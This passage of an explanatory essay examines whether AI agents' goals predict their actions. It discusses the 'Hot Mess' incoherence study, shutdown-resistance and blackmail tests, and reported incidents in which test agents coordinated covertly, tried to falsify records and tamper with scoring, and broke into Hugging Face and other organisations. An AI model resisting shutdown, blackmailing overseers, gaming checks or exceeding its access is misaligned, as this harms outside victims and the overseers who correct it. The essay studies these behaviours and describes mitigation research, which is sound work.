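The twitching robot shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a goal, but companies train models by rewarding results, such as code that passes its tests, rather than by picking a policy at random. A policy that goes round in circles gets less reward than one that finishes the job, and customers pay for the systems that complete their work. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* adds that some people will be tempted to build agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and that the most obvious way for others to compete will be to build such agents too.

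Success on long tasks is evidence that AI systems can pursue a goal consistently. By METR's tentative lower estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks that take human experts about 11 hours half the time. An agent that kept changing its aim would rarely finish a task that long.

This is good evidence that trained agents can keep to a goal when they succeed, but it is less informative about their failures. A model that completes half of all tasks of a given length might always succeed at the same half, or it might succeed in half its attempts at each task. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases or show whether the failures have anything in common.

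### Two brooms that fail eight times in ten

Suppose two brooms each try ten times to fill a cauldron, and each succeeds twice. The first broom waters the garden in its other eight attempts. The second fails in eight different ways, such as filling the bath or dropping the pail down the well. A bet on the garden wins eight times out of ten with the first broom, but the best bet with the second is a full cauldron, which wins only twice.

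Statisticians distinguish these cases by splitting a system's error into bias, which repeats, and variance, which differs between runs:

error = bias² + variance

To apply this to the brooms, we write each attempt as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the outcome that happened and a 0 for every other possible outcome. The ideal list has its 1 at "cauldron full". The error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the ideal list. A success has an error of 0, and a failure has an error of 2 because its list differs from the ideal by 1 in two places. Both brooms fail 80% of the time, so each has an average error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

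The bias is the distance between the ideal list and the average of a broom's ten lists. The first broom's average list has 0.2 for the cauldron and 0.8 for the garden, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8² = 1.28. The second broom's average list has 0.2 for the cauldron and 0.1 for each of the eight failures, so its squared bias is 0.8² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.72. The rest of the error is variance, and incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

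| | Broom that always fails in the same way | Broom that fails in eight ways |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Squared bias | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Incoherence | 20% | 55% |

The second broom fails in varied ways, but it usually leaves the cauldron empty. Because that part of its error repeats, its incoherence is well below 100%.

### The "Hot Mess" study

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, used this split to study language models. The title refers to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal.

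The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software problems, and responded to questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes in AI systems. The researchers usually collected at least 30 responses per question from each model. They then divided the total variance across a set of questions by the total error. The result is 0 if a model's errors are the same every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

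Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, and difficulty might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. Those with longer reasoning than the median were substantially more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, although the two groups were about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently almost every time, so its answers would be a poor basis for predicting whether it would resist being switched off.

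The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to suggest that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long, consistent sequences of steps.

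Averaging several responses reduced incoherence because it partly cancels random errors but not repeated ones. With o4-mini, averaging twice as many responses halved the variance. At that rate, averaging eight responses would cut the second broom's variance from 0.88 to 0.11 and its incoherence from 55% to 13%. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

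Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### Criticisms of the measure

RobertM disputes that prediction in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation in its answers, so a model that makes hardly any errors can score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. RobertM sees no reason to conclude from a high score that a model won't pursue harmful goals.

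Suppose the first broom improves until it fills the cauldron in nine attempts out of ten and waters the garden in the tenth. It still fails in only one way, but its squared bias is now 0.02 and its variance 0.18, so its incoherence has risen from 20% to 90%. A system that did its job nine times in ten and committed the same act of sabotage the tenth time would get the same score. This effect of higher accuracy can't explain the difference between longer and shorter reasoning on the same question, because accuracy was about equal, but it does complicate comparisons between weak and strong models.

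RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract emphasizes the wrong results about model size. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, another model family in the study, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest group. RobertM adds that the small networks failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

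In a reply, the research team accepted some of the criticism and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence". The team also noted that the study had not measured whether the errors within a single run are related. An agent might adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it until the run ends. Nobody could predict that goal beforehand, but someone who watched the first few steps might be able to predict the rest of the run.

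*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions what the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers shows about models. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one could support several. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers in any model.

The choice of tasks also limits what the study can show. Bias is defined relative to a correct answer, so the researchers mostly used tasks that have one, and they believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on those tasks. They worry that if an objective is faulty, bias would come to dominate as models improve. METR's comparison of five prompts suggests what this might look like, since a prediction of cheating would usually have been correct whichever prompt was used.

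### How inconsistency affects each forecast

If an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, people can't rely on it to take the route they had in mind, even if it understands them perfectly. Yudkowsky's forecast of the result also becomes less reliable, because the second broom's results vary as much as its steps. His view that results become more predictable as systems improve would hold only if systems became more reliable faster than people gave them longer and harder tasks.

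Whether we can forecast an agent's intermediate aims depends on whether its goals change between runs or within them. An agent with a different goal in each run may still seek resources in most runs, since the argument for convergence is that resources help with most goals. But if its goal keeps changing within a run, it may never hold one long enough to gather resources and use them.

The first broom has the wrong goal, but Mickey can predict its behaviour after watching a few attempts. He could lock the garden gate, though a broom with the goal of watering the garden might climb over. No single precaution would prevent all of the second broom's failures. He could still predict its results over many attempts, as an insurer does with accidents. If the proportions stayed the same, 1,000 attempts would produce about 200 full cauldrons and about 100 failures of each kind. That would help him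 plan if every failure were minor, but not if one of them would destroy the workshop.

### A test on long tasks

Incidents in which many agents worked towards one goal show that agents can fail consistently, but not how often they do. To measure this, researchers could give an agent the same job at least 30 times from the same starting point, choosing one that would take a skilled person days. They would need to record what each failed run brought about, as well as its score.

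Researchers could then pick pairs of failed runs at random and check how often both ended in the same way. Pairs from the first broom always would, and pairs from the second never would. Unlike incoherence, the share of matching pairs doesn't rise just because a system succeeds more often. Repeating the test with several sizes of one model, and with jobs that have more steps but no harder steps, would separate the effects of model size, job length and difficulty.

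Matching failures could still come from a fixed habit, like the moves in the noughts and crosses table, so the researchers would also have to block the agent's route to the wrong outcome and see what it did. If the agent reached the same outcome another way in most failed runs, and more often as jobs got longer, people would have good reason to forecast an agent's behaviour from its goal, even a wrong one. If the failures led to more varied outcomes as jobs got longer, records of past accidents would be a better guide.

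Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, but *Notes on the Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* objects that an extremely clever and consistent system could pretend to be less consistent than it is.

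## What AI agents have done on the way to their goals

Since 2025, researchers have been able to check some of these forecasts against real agents. They run controlled tests in which an agent's task conflicts with something else, usually an order to shut down, and count how often the agent puts the task first. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In each case, the agent's behaviour might come from its goal, the wording of its instructions or the setting, and predicting what agents will do elsewhere requires knowing which.

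### A maths quiz that ends early

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a fuller version of the test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. The researchers gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

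An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Omohundro's argument also predicts this result, since a model solves more problems if it keeps running. But a model might also carry on because it received two conflicting instructions and misjudged which one matters more.

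### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, tested this other explanation with colleagues at Google DeepMind. In their version of the quiz, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch problems until it saw the word "Done" before submitting its answers. On its third request, it learned that the next request would shut it down, so obeying meant losing the work it had already done. They ran each variation 1,000 times.

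| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

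Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the runs outside the 7% were not all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script. Even after the advance warning, it sometimes tried to disable the script. Whenever it failed to comply, it mentioned in its written reasoning the need to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

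With the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 runs without a failure, or 0.6% after 500 (both at 95% confidence). Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a modified version of the test. They did not report results for Grok 4, the model that resisted most often in the Palisade study. They also tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than their own, so fairly small changes in wording can matter.

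The setting may also have misled the model. Among the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those with the original instructions and 89% of those with the advance warning. One of the researchers compares the quiz to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might think the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

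Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Gemini complied even when it expected to be wiped, which supports their conclusion because a model that valued survival for its own sake would have had the most reason to resist then. Gemini also complied after submitting its answers, but this is less informative because Omohundro could also expect a model to accept shutdown once it had nothing left to achieve.

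A commenter on their article argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as the convergence thesis predicts. On this view, the clarified prompt worked only because today's models give even more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of convergence, which depends on the task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation across tasks. The researcher saw no evidence of the general kind in this test and thought the narrow kind much easier to control, because users can state limits in plain words and say that those limits take priority.

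The commenter doubted that this would work for long, since an instruction to allow shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example. Nobody can list every useful but unwanted step in a prompt. Another commenter predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. Someone else agreed, arguing that a model in such a strange situation does not know what the user intends.

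Thorstad accepts that the Palisade results give some support to the claim that future models will resist shutdown in some situations. But the study covers a single task with nothing harmful at stake, so he sees little reason to infer that models would resist shutdown when their own actions were leading to a catastrophe.

### Blackmail without a goal

The behavior reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In the best-known test, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

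In another version, which a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article quotes, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them their replacement would have exactly the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail, whereas removing the conflict had ended the resistance in the maths quiz.

The convergence thesis does not easily explain this version either, because on Yudkowsky's account of survival, an equally capable replacement with the same goals should be acceptable. Some models doubted the emails, and one wrote that the claim of identical priorities "cannot be verified". Others barely considered the replacement and reasoned that shutting them down must be bad because they had been good for the company. Some went straight to asserting that "Self-preservation is critical" or invented a rule that permitted self-preservation. The researchers suspected a combination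 of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

The emails contained both a threat to the model and an obvious way to stop that threat. The test shows that models will sometimes use such an opportunity, but it doesn't measure how often one would arise in ordinary work.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular weakness in software. The agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has succeeded. Under the instructions, it had to use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other method.

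OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, which they used as an improvised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used other people's login details, ran their own code on the company's servers and copied private data.

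About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (93% ÷ 198, compared with 7% ÷ 700). OpenAI also found that the chance of an agent taking part could rise as it reasoned more.

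The wording does not explain this case, because the instructions ruled out other methods and agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### A route that depended on a false belief

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They did not simply submit the flags, because they believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and METR thinks the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

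Hundreds of agents looked for ways to pass off illegitimate answers as legitimate. They tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that agents tested falsifying records on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, because agents hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked.

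METR used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
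| A request from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Fortune (2026) suggested early on that the agents might not have thought of this as cheating. METR later searched a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

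To predict the attack, a forecaster would have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed about the scoring. Someone who knew only the agents' goal and how OpenAI scored the test might have expected them to submit the flags and stop.

### Resources, survival and helping others

The agents' behavior fits the forecast about resources well. They gathered login details, internet access and administrator rights, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The agent that became a main coordinator of the attack reasoned that Hugging Face might hold useful records, and that it had a large budget left and so could help others too.

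Survival mattered less to them. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, so that others could learn how the test worked. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated because ending its run would forfeit its chance of success. It went ahead after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." This fits the convergence thesis, since an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to protect its run.

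The convergence thesis does less to explain why agents helped other agents with tasks different from their own. METR saw little explicit trading of favours and did not notice agents taking advantage of others' work while contributing nothing. OpenAI thinks its models began helping each other because they generalised from training in which they learned to work together through an official tool.

The agents' ethical limits would also have been hard to guess. One refused to take part in the attack. Another asked on the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a third vetoed the email as social engineering, although agents on the same board were breaking into computers. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

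Despite this effort, METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scoring program by July 13, when its investigation period ended. Many agents had stopped abruptly on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. This case gives little support to Yudkowsky's view that results are easier to predict than steps, but the tasks were impossible, so it is hardly a fair test.

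### An outlier with a history

OpenAI calls the breach "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions its customers use, which is good evidence that the setting mattered.

However, OpenAI's own report describes similar conduct going back two months. On May 8, an agent in training could not open files it needed for its task, so it tried to gain internet access without permission. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of May, agents had built a message board and gained unauthorised internet access. In late June, they obtained administrator rights to the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but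 on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Training had also rewarded some of this conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set one. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply during that run.

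According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A forecaster who had seen the records from May could reasonably have expected agents with blocked tasks to look for a way out and share what they found. They might even have thought of Hugging Face as a target, since agents had already used exposed login details for its site that month. The size of the attack would have been harder to foresee. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

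METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says that no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

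### Tests that reached real computers

Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The task was again to find a flag. The models were given a fictional scenario in which the flag was on another machine, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The earliest incidents were in April.

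Anthropic says the models had their normal safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that usually guard against misuse. It began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

The setting seems to matter most, since the task called for breaking into a machine. If the models thought the outside computers were part of the fiction, they were following their instructions as they understood them. The testers were also wrong about the setting, because they believed the environment was closed.

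The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions online in 10 of the 122 runs it examined. That is about 8% of runs. Even if the runs were independent, the sample is small enough that the underlying rate could be between about 4% and 15%.

### Which views had predicted these cases

None of these cases followed the expected route throughout, but they depart from it in different ways.

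| Case | Goal set | Route expected | What happened | Which view had predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown test | Solve a list of maths problems | Accept the shutdown partway through | The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time under the original instructions | Convergence: a model solves more problems if it keeps running |
| Blackmail test | None, in one version | Let the shutdown go ahead | Most models resorted to blackmail | Convergence in general, but not for a replacement with the same goals |
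| Hugging Face | Retrieve a flag through a specified weakness | Work alone in a closed environment | About 700 agents took part in an attack on another company | Convergence for the gathering of access, but not for the help given to other agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Find a flag in a fictional scenario | Stay inside the test environment | Models broke into three real organisations | Merton's view that ignorance leads to unforeseen consequences |
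| AI Security Institute's tests | Complete the assigned task | Take no unsanctioned action online | Agents took 19 such actions in 10 runs and none in the other 112 | The intended-route view for most runs, but not for the 10 |

The convergence thesis does best in this table, but it predicted only general kinds of step. "The agents will seek more access" would have been correct whether the agents politely asked a dataset's owner for access or broke in, and that difference is what matters to Hugging Face's security staff.

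### The runs nobody hears about

These incidents became public because they surprised or harmed someone. An agent that fails an impossible task and stops does not make the news. Ten reported break-ins would be alarming in 100 tests but much less so in a million. For most kinds of test, nobody outside the companies knows how many were run.

If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% of the agents in the Hugging Face case were on the message board, and at most about 3.5% took part in the attack. Yet METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Knowing that an agent was on the message board would therefore have been far more useful for predicting whether it would attack than knowing its goal alone.

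Nearly all of the 700 attackers ran on the same model, and they shared discoveries through the same message board, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The attack counts as one event in estimating how often large tests end this way, and the total number of such tests is unknown.

Selective reporting also distorts the comparison between the views. Few published incidents involve an agent doing what its users had in mind, so we can't use them to estimate how often Pinker and Loosemore's prediction fails. They probably also make the convergence thesis look more successful than it is, because a break-in has a victim who may report it, while an agent that takes a strange route without gaining access to anything may go unnoticed. Published incidents are better evidence against claims that something never happens, such as the claim that a capable agent will never attack an outside company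 to pass a test.

Serious cases can go unreported too. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest incidents for about three months, and OpenAI found much of the earlier misconduct only when it searched old training records. So the true rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

### Forecasts recorded before the agents start

One of METR's investigators titled an essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Even a specialist's surprise is weak evidence about which view gives the best forecasts, because people's memories of what they expected are unreliable. In a fairer test, supporters of each view would record probabilities before the agents start, and researchers would then publish the outcome of every run, including the uneventful ones.

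One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average over all runs of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose several forecasters had each chosen one probability of an unsanctioned action and used it for all 122 of the AI Security Institute's runs.

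| Probability given to every run | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 |
| 8% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.089 |
| 90% | 0.744 |

A forecaster who expected almost no trouble would have scored nearly as well as one who knew the true rate. One who gave every run a 90% chance of trouble, reasoning that access helps with almost any goal, would have scored terribly. Scoring much better than 0.075 would have required picking out the runs most likely to go wrong, rather than giving every run the same probability.

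Researchers could test what makes prediction possible by giving forecasters different information. Some would know only the agent's goal. Others would also know whether any model had solved the task and which tools the agent could access, or would see records of the same model's earlier runs. If the records helped far more than the goal did, studying an agent's past behaviour would be a better way to predict its actions than reasoning from its goal.

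The questions should cover different levels of detail: whether the agent will succeed, whether it will seek access nobody gave it, which system it will approach and what else it will change. Someone who relies on convergence should predict well whether the agent seeks access, but may do no better than others at predicting which system it approaches. If Yudkowsky is right, forecasts of success should become more accurate as agents become more capable, even if forecasts of their exact steps do not.

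## Whether a system can be built to keep to a predictable route

Designers can also try to make a system more predictable by changing how they build it. They can give it a reason to leave unrelated things alone, limit how hard it searches for a slightly better result, require someone to approve each step in advance, or make it write down its plan first. Researchers have tried versions of all four ideas, mostly in small simulated worlds and more recently on language models.

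### Penalising lost options

A penalty for breaking the vase left the lamp unprotected, and nobody can list every object in a large environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that needs no list. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world is from a baseline state chosen for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban on irreversible actions, the penalty lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. It still deters the agent from breaking a vase just to save a couple of steps.

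Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring d by relative reachability, which is the loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world, averaged over all states. With two vases, there are four possible arrangements of intact and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, and breaking both puts three out of reach, so the second break adds to the penalty. If d measured only whether the agent could still return to the baseline, breaking 99 more vases after the first would add nothing, because the agent already couldn't return.

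Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, extended the idea from states to goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with its task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is the sum, over all these goals, of

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal perfectly. The agent divides the sum by the total it could have expected after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts this from its task reward.

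We can apply this to the robot that reaches a door in 6 steps by breaking a vase, in 7 by breaking a lamp, or in 8 without damage. Without a penalty, the routes score 14, 13 and 12. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives a random score between 0 and 1 to each of the four arrangements of vase and lamp. While both objects are intact, the robot can still bring about any arrangement, and the best of four random scores is 4/5 on average. After it breaks one, two arrangements remain, and the best of two scores is 2/3 on average. The loss of 2/15 is one sixth of 4/5, so the penalty is about λ/6. If λ is 18, breaking either object lowers a route's score by 3. The routes then score 11, 10 and 12, so the robot takes the 8-step route without anyone having to specify that vases or lamps matter.

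This simplified calculation ignores the small changes in ability that come from moving about. Turner and colleagues also found that five random auxiliary goals were enough in their simulated grids. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is usually linked to the ability to achieve others, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to protect anything in particular.

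Random goals don't reflect what an object is worth, however, so the robot would get the same penalty for destroying a paper cup as for destroying an heirloom. The designer also has to choose λ, the weight on the penalty, so that it is large enough to prevent side effects but small enough that the agent still does its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

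### Choosing the baseline

A penalty for changing the world can itself cause strange behaviour, depending on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a dish off the belt in a sushi restaurant, so that a customer can't eat it |
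| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | An agent driving a car pays no penalty for spilling coffee, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing |

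In the experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. Several versions with the inaction baseline put the vase back. Stepwise inaction avoided both problems, though the coffee example shows that it has problems of its own.

It also needs an addition to deal with delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt leaves it intact for the moment, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one after its action and one after doing nothing. This brings back the difficulty of tracing consequences, because an agent that does not know that a marsh protects the town from floods will predict the same flooding with or without the marsh.

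An agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would lose if shut down. To discourage this, Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. The simplest version of their agent still disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the difference between staying on and being off. Penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

These experiments used tiny grids. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method compares every pair of states, which soon becomes impossible in larger environments. A room with 30 objects, each either intact or broken, has more than a billion possible states.

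### Penalties for language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure game that offered about five actions at each step. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored every action on a different criterion, such as honesty or harm. The penalty for an action was the total difference between its scores and those of the available action with the fewest ethical violations.

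The method adjusts λ during the game to meet a target rate of violations. With a target of 10%, an avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09, and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near 10%. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Rate of violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
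| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the action with the fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |

The mildest target reduced violations by about 40% with no apparent loss of reward, and the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. The rewards have margins of 7 to 13 points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

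The test is less general than the work that inspired it, because the researchers told the overseers which kinds of harm to look for. The method also needs feedback after each step on whether a violation occurred. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

Companies have simpler safeguards related to these penalties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, but the paper also cites a program that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The program would stop an agent from deleting the only copy of some passwords if it could tell that no other copy existed.

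### Picking a good plan instead of the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard a system optimizes. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted source of plans, such as those a human expert might make, weighted by how likely the expert is to choose each one. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of relying on the source.

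Suppose one in 10,000 of the source's plans ends in disaster, and q is 0.1. Out of every 10,000 plans, the quantilizer chooses at random among the 1,000 with the highest scores. At worst, the disastrous plan is one of these, so the quantilizer picks it one time in 1,000. A maximizer would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

The limit would help the company whose system searched 10,000 business plans for the highest score and almost always picked a worthless sham. One plan in 1,000 was a sham, and the values of the genuine plans were spread evenly between 0 and 10.

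| Share of plans the quantilizer picks from | Chance of picking a sham | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 9.4 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Picking from the top 10% gives up very little here. The company still has to choose q, but for that it needs only a rough idea of how much harm the source's plans do. It doesn't need to know what the shams look like or why they score so well.

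Quantilizers should also avoid some of the strangest routes. Few doctors would propose giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, so that plan would rarely appear in a source based on doctors, even if it led to a cure quickly. Someone who knows the source can therefore predict the kinds of plan a quantilizer will choose, but not the exact plan, because it chooses at random.

The bound is weaker when the system makes many decisions. If it uses a new 0.1-quantilizer for each one, a particular pair of choices can be 100 times as likely as under the source, and a series of four can be 10,000 times as likely. A disaster that requires four specific choices, and that the source would cause once in 10,000 attempts, could then become certain. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the limit at ten times, but the system has to commit to a plan in advance, including how it will respond to whatever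 happens.

The source of the plans also has to be safe enough to begin with. In METR's comparison of prompts, agents cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. If such an agent supplied the plans, a limit of ten times that rate would be above 100%, so it wouldn't restrict cheating.

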